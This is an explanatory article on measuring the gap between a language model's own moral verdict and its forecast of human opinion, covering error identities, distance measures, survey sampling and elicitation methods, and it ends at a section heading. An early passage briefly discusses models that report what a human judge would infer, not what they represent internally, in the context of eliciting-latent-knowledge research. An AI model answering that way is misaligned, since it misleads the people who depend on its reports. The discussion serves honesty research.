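# When a Language Model's Moral Verdict Differs from Its Forecast of Human Opinion: Distinctive Verdict or Bad Forecast?

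## What is a verdict gap, and how can a wrong forecast produce one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually give a yes or a no, with reasons, when asked whether a person should report a friend who has committed a burglary. They will also predict what most people would judge right in that case. The first answer is a verdict, and the second is a forecast of human opinion. Researchers ask for both because they sometimes differ, and the difference is called the verdict gap. The gap may mean that the model has a moral view of its own, but a wrong forecast can also produce it. Telling which has happened requires a survey of actual people and a little arithmetic.

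### Why ask for both

Developers train language models on human writing and then reward the answers that human raters prefer. A model could do well at both stages by predicting what people would say, without any further standard of right and wrong. If a model only repeats the opinion it expects people to hold, its verdict should match its forecast. When the two differ, the model seems to be doing something besides repeating that opinion, which may or may not be independent judgment.

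In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) criticize evaluations of moral ability for conflating two tasks, predicting human moral judgments and reasoning soundly about morals. They compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. If asked for its own answer and for a forecast of people's answers, it would give the same response to both. A competent mathematician who also knew people's habits would give an answer that differed from the forecast on exactly the questions that people get wrong.

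This worry is a form of a general problem in AI safety, how to get a model to report what it knows when its questioners cannot check, which Paul Christiano and colleagues called "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that training with feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that a model reports honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem concerns questions of fact, such as whether the sun was shining, and a moral verdict may not report such a fact. The difficulty still carries over in part, because approval during training does not reveal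 whether a model is making moral judgments or predicting human ones.

Survey researchers were asking people this pair of questions long before anyone asked language models. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) collects each respondent's answer and their prediction of how others will answer, then scores the two so that respondents do best by answering honestly. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts this method to train language models out of telling users what they want to hear.

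### Three numbers and an identity

Three quantities can be compared for one moral question on one scale, such as the percentage who approve of an act. The model's verdict, v, is its own answer, either as a rating or as the share of its repeated answers that approve. The forecast, f, is the model's stated or implied prediction of how a named group of people would answer the same question. The several ways to obtain a forecast do not all give the same number. The human benchmark, t, is how a sample of that group actually answered.

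From these come three differences. The verdict gap is v − f. The forecast error is f − t, positive when the model expects more approval than there is. It has a human counterpart: Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, borrow the term "Perception Gap" for the distance between a person's estimate of how many hold a view and the percentage who do. The true difference, v − t, is the distance between the model's verdict and people's answers. Subtract t from both v and f and the gap does not change, so

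v − f = (v − t) − (f − t).

The verdict gap is the true difference minus the forecast error. Four invented cases, each with 70% of people approving, show what can follow.

| Case | Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 70 | −20 | 0 | +20 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 70 | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 70 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
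| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 | +10 | −10 |

In case A, the model's verdict matches human opinion exactly. The 20-point gap between its verdict and its forecast exists only because the forecast of approval is too high, so the gap is not evidence of a distinctive verdict. In case B, the forecast is accurate and the verdict differs from it, so the gap does reflect a distinctive verdict. Case D has the same gap as case B, but half of it is forecast error.

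In Case C, the model is 20 points more approving than people are, but the gap is zero. The model could have merely repeated a bad forecast, or it could have reached its verdict in some other way and then forecast that people would share it. A true difference therefore shows that the model's verdict differs from people's opinions, but doesn't show why.

The gap, v − f, does not include t, so a researcher can compute it without surveying anyone, but it gives no information about what people think. Knowing how far forecasts usually miss helps, because the identity implies that the true difference equals the gap plus the forecast error. If forecasts on a certain kind of question never miss by more than 10 points, a gap of 20 means the true difference is between 10 and 30. If they can miss by up to 25, the range is −5 to 45, and even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

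On yes-or-no questions, a firm verdict will nearly always differ from the opinion of a divided population, because it is one verdict and the population holds many. Someone who approves of an act will answer yes every time they are asked, so their v is 100 on a percentage scale. If 70% of the public approves, that person shows a "true difference" of 30 points, and so does every other member of the public who approves. Graded ratings have less of this problem, since one can compare the model's rating with the average human rating.

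### Two studies that asked both questions

Some published gaps compare a model's moral verdict with its forecast of what people do, rather than what they think is right. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models read short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, with variation in how well the witness knows the culprit. The models answered yes to "Is it right to report it in that situation?" in over 90% of cases on average, and to "Do people report it in that situation?" in about half. Their answers to a third question, "Do you report it?", stayed close to their answers about what is right.

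That looks like a gap of 40 points or more, but the second question is about what people would do. Someone can consistently believe that nearly everyone thinks it is right to report a thieving brother and that half of them would keep quiet. The models were never asked to forecast moral opinion, which is f in the identity, and the prompt named no population. The benchmark is also limited, since it relies on four annotators who went through 80 of the scenarios and marked whether each case *should* be reported. The models' predictions of what people do differed from those marks by about 23 points on average, a figure that mixes forecast error with the ordinary difference between what people endorse and what they do.

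In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) matched the two questions. They showed 4,407 statements to 2,046 people and 35 models, and asked whether the respondent agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. The models' two answers differed about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree. Of the 21 people who rated that statement, 12 agreed, so the forecast was correct and the verdict differed from the majority's, as in case B.

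The statements test common sense in general, and few of them are moral, but the design is the one needed to apply the identity. Its scoring is coarse, because a forecast that "most people agree" counts as correct whether 57% or 97% of people agree. A model could therefore badly misjudge the size of a majority without lowering its score.

### When the average is right and the forecast is wrong

A single percentage also doesn't show how people's answers are spread. Suppose a survey offers four answers about some act, from "always wrong" to "always acceptable", and two models forecast the result.

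| Answer | People | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Always wrong | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 2. Usually wrong | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| 3. Usually acceptable | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| 4. Always acceptable | 40% | 10% | 100% |

Forecast 1 exactly matches the average answer (2.5 on the scale of 1 to 4) and the share of people who find the act acceptable (50%). But it predicts mild opinions, when the public is actually split into two strongly opposed groups.

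Total variation distance reveals the mistake. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and the benchmark for each answer. For forecast 1, that is half of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) describes it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match. The paper illustrates the scale with a real question about how much people worry about paying bills. Among all Americans, 34% answer "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among those earning $100,000 or more, the shares are 12%, 43% and 45%, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.22.

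Forecast 2, in which everyone finds the act always acceptable, also scores 0.6. The equal scores seem wrong, because forecast 1's misplaced answers are all only one step from where they belong. Wasserstein distance accounts for the number of steps. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) defines it as the minimal cost of moving the mass of one distribution until it matches the other, and on an ordered scale the cost of a move is its length. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring it on agree–disagree questions: a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" should count as a smaller difference than a shift to "strongly disagree".

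The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals, counted from the bottom of the scale. For people, the totals after the first three answers are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. For forecast 1 they are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.6 of a step per respondent. For forecast 2 the totals are all zero, so the differences are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the distance is 1.5 steps. Many researchers divide by the longest possible move, here three steps, to get a score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.2 for forecast 1 and 0.5 for forecast 2. When the answers have no order, as in a choice among religions, every move counts equally and total variation is the appropriate measure.

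The choice of error measure can change the conclusion about how good a forecast is. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had base models answer 59 four-option survey questions as individual respondents. Base models continue text and have not been trained as assistants. The researchers compared the resulting distributions with a uniform forecast, which gives each option a quarter of the answers. The models beat the uniform forecast in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. The models often put answers in the right region of the scale but on the wrong option.

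### The benchmark is an estimate

So far t has stood for what people think. In practice it is what some sample of them answered, and another sample would have answered a little differently. For a percentage, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) gives the expected size of the miss, with t written as a fraction and n for the number of independent respondents, as roughly

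√(2 / πn) × √(t(1 − t)).

With 500 respondents and an even split, the expected miss is 1.8 points, which is small compared with the gaps in the table of cases. With 23 respondents, the average number per statement in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, it is about 8 points. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that a group of 15 respondents makes a less stable benchmark than one of 350. By the same formula, the expected miss is about 10 points for the group of 15 and 2 points for the group of 350.

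Sampling error in the survey shifts the true difference and the forecast error by the same amount, because both are measured against t. If the survey in case A had found 60% approval when the truth was 70%, the model's verdict would have appeared distinctive by 10 points and its forecast would have appeared wrong by 30. The gap would still have been −20.

Over many questions, such accidents tend to cancel in the signed differences but not in total variation or Wasserstein distance. These distances cannot be negative, so noise raises them, and even a perfect forecast scores above zero. Meister and colleagues found that samples of 30 draws from the true distribution had an average total variation distance of 0.115 from it. The best model forecast in their comparison scored 0.226.

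Noise of this kind can be mistaken for a finding. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models predict the survey answers of narrow demographic groups. The errors appeared largest for unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, as though models struggled with people who don't fit stereotypes. But unusual groups also have few survey respondents, and the pattern disappeared among groups with at least 100.

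### Which people?

A benchmark of human opinion describes a particular population, and populations differ widely on moral questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 39% of American adults call homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 5% in both Germany and Sweden. Pew Research Center's *In 25-country survey, Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens* (2026) reports that 89% of Indonesians and 71% of Italians consider gambling morally wrong, while two-thirds of Australians consider it acceptable or not a moral issue.

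Suppose a model forecasts that 5% of people think homosexuality is wrong. That forecast is exactly right for Germans but 34 points too low for Americans. When a forecast about group A is scored against group B, the measured error is the real forecast error plus the difference between the groups: f(A) − t(B) = (f(A) − t(A)) + (t(A) − t(B)). In this example, the difference between the groups accounts for all 34 points. The verdict gap also depends on which group the forecast is about. If the model's own verdict matched the German figure, there would be no gap between it and an accurate forecast for Germany, but a 34-point gap between it and an accurate forecast for the United States. If a prompt asks only what "people" think, nobody can tell which of these the researcher has measured.

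Much of the research on models and morals relies on people who were easy to reach. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a large collection of everyday social rules, got its judgments from 137 paid online workers. The workers also estimated how many people would agree with each judgment, and women and city dwellers tended to expect more agreement. Other benchmarks, including *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), use judgments from commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

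Such commenters may not be representative of a nation, since 44% of Reddit's users are aged 18 to 29, as Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) note in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*. They sorted 369,161 of the forum's posts into 29 types of dilemma, then collected new dilemmas from 510 Americans chosen to match the census and had other participants judge them. The types condemned most on the forum also tended to be condemned most in the second study, with a correlation of 0.68, so the two groups agree fairly well about which kinds of conduct are worse. But the correlation would be the same if one group were harsher throughout, so it doesn't show that they condemn equally often, and forecast error depends on how often people condemn.

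The specification must also include the question's wording and the survey's date. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that Americans could answer "morally wrong" where respondents elsewhere could answer "morally unacceptable". Respondents everywhere could also answer "not a moral issue", so a model that forecasts a yes-or-no split is forecasting the results of a different survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested their models on answers from 2019, although the training text ran into 2024 and 2025, so some of the apparent error may reflect changes in opinion since 2019.

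The blogger dynomight was careful about the population but had no benchmark for the forecasts. Eight models and 1,547 readers of the blog estimated what percentage of "current Western adults" would agree with various moral claims, some ordinary and some very strange. The readers gave their personal opinions separately, because they are not average Western adults; about 12% of them personally favoured killing a rich, dying grandmother to give her money to charity. The models' estimates were fairly close to the readers' estimates, but nobody surveyed Western adults to check either set.

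## How is a forecast drawn from a model, and how much does the method matter?

Dynomight obtained forecasts by asking models directly for a percentage. Researchers also commonly read off the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, ask it the same question many times, or have it answer as a series of invented people. These methods can produce very different numbers from the same model for the same question, and some yield no forecast. The result depends heavily on whether the prompt names a group of people.

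| Method | If the prompt names nobody | If the prompt names a person or group |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | The model's own verdict | A role-play |
| Repeated sampling | The model's own verdict | A role-play |
| Simulated respondents | Not applicable | A role-play; the counted answers imply a forecast |
| Direct estimate | A forecast for an unspecified population | A forecast for that group |

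In a role-play, the model answers as if it were someone else. Its answers become a forecast only when a researcher uses their distribution to estimate the distribution of opinion in a group.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends just before the letter of a multiple-choice answer, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to sum to one. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how important family is in the respondent's life. A model might give "very important" a probability of 0.21, "rather important" 0.65, and the other two options 0.10 and 0.04. If it always picks the most probable token, it will answer "rather important"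 every time.

When the prompt names nobody, these probabilities describe how the model itself would answer, so they are evidence about v. A 50–50 split between two options means that the model's own answer would vary from one attempt to the next, not that the model forecasts an even split among people. In practice, it can be unclear whether a prompt calls for the model's own answer or a forecast of other people's. To get answers for no particular group, Liu and colleagues dropped the group's name from their prompt, which left an instruction to "simulate an answer" without specifying whose.

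Token probabilities also have technical problems. Anthropic does not provide them for its models. Models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided token probabilities in their main tests.

Repeated sampling gives nearly the same distribution more slowly, since each answer is a random draw from the model's probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether such draws can reproduce a known distribution. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

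The model's probabilities explain the failure. Under the 70–30 instruction, GPT-4o made one answer about 2.5 million times as probable as the other. Users can flatten a model's probabilities by raising its temperature, T, a setting that changes the odds between two answers to

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

OpenAI's service allows temperatures up to 2, and at 2 the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1. Odds of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17.

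Jang and colleagues traced much of this collapse to post-training. They ran the same five sampling tasks on versions of the OLMo-2 model released from each stage of its training. The average total variation distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further training of another base model on computer code did not have this effect, so the cause seems to be training a model to follow instructions, rather than more training of any kind. These comparisons cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

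Repeated sampling is therefore a reasonable way to measure how firm a model's verdict is, but a poor way to forecast opinion. If a model approves of an act in all 100 samples, v is 100. A researcher who reads that result as a forecast that everyone approves is using v as f, and will find a verdict gap of zero whatever the model would have predicted.

### Simulated respondents

Role-play can supply some of the missing variety, because each prompt can describe a different person. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play each of the 2,012 Singaporeans who had answered the World Values Survey. This is an international survey of beliefs and morals. Each person was described by 14 characteristics, including age, religion, education and job, and the model answered as that person 30 times. It answered one question or a small block of questions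 at a time in the "slow" version, and the whole questionnaire at once in the "fast" version.

Counting such answers gives a good forecast only if the simulated people vary as much as real ones, including people who share a profile, and they usually vary less. In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 profiles with six characteristics each and 100 five-option questions from Pew surveys. They repeated some pairs of profile and question 50 times each, and in 57% of these pairs GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The average total variation distance between the resulting forecasts and the real answers was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single direct estimate without profiles.

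In case the profiles were the problem, the researchers replaced them with profiles of people who had actually answered each question. The error was 0.48, no better than before. The direct estimates were more accurate even where the model was less well informed. On the 25 questions where they were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated respondents.

Newer models have the same problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared pairs of people matched by sex, age group, education and region. Two real people chose an identical pair of options in 4% to 8% of cases, while two simulated by GPT-6-sol did so in 46% to 47%.

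Varying the prompt partly helps. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36, but the forecast was still much worse than the direct estimate. They do not know why such superficial changes alter an answer that otherwise hardly varies.

In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They gave 30 profiles per group to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had it state percentages for each profile instead of choosing an answer, and averaged the results. Each output is an estimate for people like the one described, since a single person would not answer "30% A". Detailed profiles helped little. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the error was 0.151 for prompts that mentioned one characteristic, such as being male.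 It was 0.169 both for prompts with no information about the respondent and for profiles that a model had written from people's film reviews.

### Direct estimates and the benchmark by Meister and colleagues

For a direct estimate, the researcher asks the model to write a percentage for each option, so the model doesn't have to behave randomly or pretend to be anyone. This advantage is especially clear when there are many possible answers. In a test of travel preferences in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single destination produced only two different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35.

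Meister and colleagues compared the methods systematically in a benchmark posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They first gave the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated value. The model came much closer when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips in one reply or simply stated the percentages. This test is easy because the prompt contains the answer, but it shows that token probabilities can be wrong even when the model has all the information it needs.

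The benchmark itself uses three sets of questions:

- 100 contentious questions from Pew's American surveys, scored separately for Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans.
- 100 questions from international surveys, chosen because countries disagreed about them. One asks about the morality of drinking alcohol, which 95% of Pakistani respondents but only 6% of Japanese respondents called unacceptable.
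- A new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books from a list of 235.

The figures below are total variation distances from the human answers, averaged over all three sets. Every prompt named the group, and half also included that group's real answers to five similar questions.

| Model | Direct estimate | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
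| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

A uniform forecast, which gives every option the same probability, had an error of 0.363. The token probabilities did worse because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Meister and colleagues also tried flattening the probabilities, with the temperature chosen to best fit the human answers. Even with this advantage, GPT-4's error fell to 0.273, still higher than the error of its direct estimates, and Llama's hardly improved.

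Every model described the distribution more accurately than it could produce examples from it. The 30-answer replies had 9% more error than the direct estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% more for Claude Opus, which had both the best direct estimates and the largest gap.

Direct estimates lost this advantage on the Pew questions when the prompt named no group. GPT-4's direct estimates missed by 0.400, and its 30-answer replies missed by 0.389. A single forecast for people in general cannot fit both Democrats and Republicans on questions that divide them, whatever method produces it.

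Meister and colleagues recruited online workers to see how well people do at the same task. Each worker gave a verdict by answering the survey question personally, then a forecast by estimating how Americans, or a named group, would answer. On the Pew and book questions, the workers' estimates missed by 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4 and 0.219 for Claude Opus. Although the models did better, Meister and colleagues think the comparison reflects badly on them, because earlier research found that people are poor judges of what their political opponents believe.

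A direct estimate is a forecast, though researchers may describe it as the model's own opinion. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models assign percentages to the answers of 144 World Values Survey questions and called the results the models' opinion distributions. Their later paper gives the wording of a similar prompt, which tells the model to rely on "your understanding of how humans may respond". A model that follows this instruction predicts what people think, even if the prompt names no country. If its percentages resemble American survey results, the model may be predicting that people answer as Americans do, so the resemblance is not evidence that it agrees with Americans.

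### Two forecasts for the same group

Direct estimates and token probabilities can disagree even about which answer is the most common. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on World Values Survey questions, using three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The most likely answer differed between the two methods for 37% of questions on average, although both prompts named the same country.

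Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most common answer. On a measure that gives full credit for the right option and partial credit for a nearby one, the direct estimates scored 0.765 to 0.809 and the token probabilities scored 0.748 to 0.813. The direct estimates did much better at matching the whole distribution, because of how widely they spread the answers. Their scores, calculated as one minus the Wasserstein distance as a fraction of its maximum, were 0.843 to 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804 for the token probabilities.

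Liu and colleagues measured this spread by normalised entropy. For n options with shares p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n,

which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The average for people was 0.766. Direct estimates were flatter, at 0.83 to 0.87, and token probabilities were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. If a question had only two options, the human figure would correspond to a majority of about 78%. The direct estimates would correspond to majorities of 71% to 74%, and the token probabilities to majorities of 89% to 97.5%.

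These figures come from prompts that named no country, while the human figure is an average over 66 countries and regions. That comparison is slightly unfair to the direct estimates, because the combined population of many countries is more divided than the average country. But the pattern also appears when the prompt names the group. Across six models and three sets of questions, the average entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.85 for direct estimates and 0.32 for token probabilities.

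### Why Mongolia scored so well

A forecast that is too flat will look accurate when people are evenly divided. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues noticed that the estimates of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in Mongolia surprisingly well, and suggested that the model had picked up indirect signals from regional media. The 2026 paper offers a simpler explanation. OLMo-3.1-32B had seen almost no Mongolian text, yet its estimates matched opinion in Mongolia better than in any other country but one. Both its estimates and Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options.

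The scores of a uniform forecast make this clear. Higher is better here, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Country | OLMo's direct estimates | Uniform forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The prompt did not name a country, so the model made a single forecast, which Liu and colleagues compared with each country in turn. The scores for the United States and Mongolia are nearly equal, but a flat forecast, which gives every answer the same probability and requires no knowledge of the population, would get most of Mongolia's score. This matters particularly for moral questions, because researchers are most interested in contested ones, and a flat forecast scores well on those.

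Naming the population helps. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt specified a Chinese respondent. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.817 to 0.863, and to 0.883 when the prompt was also in Chinese.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, with weight w on the token probabilities and 1 − w on the direct estimate. They choose w so that the mixture's most likely answer is usually the one the model would actually give. Across six models, agreement with that answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, and Mongolia fell from second place to tenth in OLMo's ranking. But the average total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for describing how a model will behave when it plays a member of the group, but it is a worse forecast of the group's opinion than the direct estimate alone.

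### Base models and post-trained models

The best method also depends on the kind of model. In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared role-play, which they call "emulation", with direct estimates, which they call "estimation", in three base models and the post-trained version of each. The models had to match the answers to 59 Pew questions on economic matters, both for Americans in general and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

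For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, without seeing the options. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models were told to answer as a survey participant. Another language model then matched each answer to an option, agreeing with a human annotator in 74% of 200 test cases. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each. The table shows average errors, with the Wasserstein distance measured in steps along the answer scale.

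| Model | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo-3-7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
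| Olmo-3-32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | not tested | not tested |
| Uniform forecast | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

Post-training made every model worse at emulation. All three post-trained models did worse than a uniform forecast, as measured by total variation, and they also exaggerated the differences between groups. Post-training improved estimation in the two larger model pairs and hardly changed it in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6's direct estimates were the best forecasts in the study, with about half the error of the uniform forecast. Their error ranged from 0.119 for very liberal Americans to 0.174 for very conservative ones.

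However, direct estimates are not always better. Olmo-3-7B's base version forecast opinion more accurately by emulation (0.248) than either version did by estimation (0.278 and 0.285). The advantage of direct estimates is safest to assume for large, post-trained models, which are the ones people usually question about morals. Anthropic has not released a base version of Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody outside the company can check whether emulation by that version would be even more accurate.

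Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, so a simulated Republican is the assistant's impression of one. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes answers less varied. Experiments by Jang and colleagues favour the simpler explanation, since post-trained models also gave nearly identical answers when asked for random numbers, where there was nobody to imitate. Both effects could still be present.

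A base model answers a moral question as whichever speaker the preceding text suggests. This makes its "own verdict" in the first table of this section much harder to interpret than that of a post-trained model, which usually answers as the same assistant.

### One verdict, two gaps

Suppose a model's verdict is v and two methods of drawing its forecast give f₁ and f₂. The gap between verdict and forecast is v − f₁ under the first method and v − f₂ under the second, so switching from the first to the second adds f₁ − f₂ to the gap. The gap changes sign if the verdict lies between the two forecasts.

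The entropy figures suggest that this will happen fairly often. When most people approve of an act, token probabilities and simulated respondents tend to overstate the size of the majority, provided they favour the right side, while direct estimates tend to understate it. The two kinds of forecast then fall on opposite sides of the true figure, and a verdict can fall between them.

In the Singapore study by Lam and colleagues, respondents rated how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For prostitution, the human average was 2.73, while GPT-5.4's simulated respondents averaged 3.08 with the slow method and 2.55 with the fast one. For homosexuality, the human average was 3.38, and the slow and fast forecasts were 5.05 and 4.20. Suppose the model's own ratings, which the study did not collect, were 2.80 for prostitution and 4.60 for homosexuality.

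| Act and method | Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostitution, slow | 2.80 | 3.08 | 2.73 | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.35 |
| Prostitution, fast | 2.80 | 2.55 | 2.73 | +0.25 | +0.07 | −0.18 |
| Homosexuality, slow | 4.60 | 5.05 | 3.38 | −0.45 | +1.22 | +1.67 |
| Homosexuality, fast | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.38 | +0.40 | +1.22 | +0.82 |

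On prostitution, the model's verdict almost exactly matches real opinion, but the model would seem stricter than the public it expects under one method and more permissive under the other. The forecast errors have opposite signs in this case, but the gap between verdict and forecast also changes sign in the homosexuality example, where both forecasts overestimate how accepting Singaporeans are. The slow method would be especially misleading there, because it makes the model look less accepting than the public when its verdict is 1.22 points more accepting.

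The two methods in this study differ only in how many questions the model receives at once, and their forecasts erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 items, including eight on immigration. Methods that differ more, such as role-play and direct estimates, could more easily err in opposite directions.

A firm answer to a yes-or-no question cannot produce a reversal. If the model always approves, v is 100 and no forecast can be higher, so the gap is never negative. The forecasting method still affects the size of the gap. For the same verdict, a forecast of 72% gives a gap of 28 points, and a forecast of 97% gives a gap of 3.

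## How close do models come to people's moral judgments?

How much a verdict gap can reveal depends on how far models usually are from the human benchmark. In the best-known study, from 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Its ratings correlated at .95 with people's average ratings. The researchers had first shown it people's average ratings for 16 similar scenarios, as the Brazilian journalist Vaiano reported in *A ética segundo ChatGPT*. The model's answers were verdicts, because it was told simply to rate each act, but the examples also showed it how people use the scale.

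A model's moral ratings can correlate at .95 with people's without closely matching them, because correlation does not measure agreement. Much of the later argument about how well models match people depends on this distinction.

### Why a high correlation can hide large errors

Over a set of acts, the correlation between a model's ratings v and people's average ratings t is

r = average of (v − v̄)(t − t̄) ÷ (s_v × s_t),

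where v̄ and t̄ are the averages over all the acts, and s_v and s_t are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings spread. Subtracting the averages removes any overall shift between the two sets of ratings, and dividing by the standard deviations removes any stretch. Three invented models, each rating six acts, show the consequence.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | Act 5 | Act 6 | Correlation | Average miss |
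|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Stretched | −3.9 | −2.6 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Shifted | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Two points only | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | .93 | 2.0 |

The last model only sorts acts into good and bad. Its ratings differ from people's by 2 points on average, a quarter of the scale's length, yet still correlate with them at .93.

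Mean squared error, the average of (v − t)², does measure agreement, and it splits into three parts:

mean squared error = (v̄ − t̄)² + (s_v − s_t)² + 2 s_v s_t (1 − r).

The error has three parts, which come from a shift, a difference in spread, and imperfect correlation. For the two-point model they are 0, 3.39 and 1.28, so nearly three quarters of its error comes from the difference in spread, which does not affect the correlation.

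Published ratings show the same thing. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had people and models rate 30 scenarios from the 2023 study, lightly edited into a common format. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at .99, but they differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.89 points and were more extreme on 29 of the 30 scenarios. For example, people's average rating for copying a classmate's answers in an exam was −2.24, while the model's rating was −3.80.

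A correlation of .99 was also easy to get, because people rated each of these 30 acts either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rule that gave 4 to every act people approved of and −4 to the rest would also have correlated with their ratings at .99.

### Extreme ratings and few scale points

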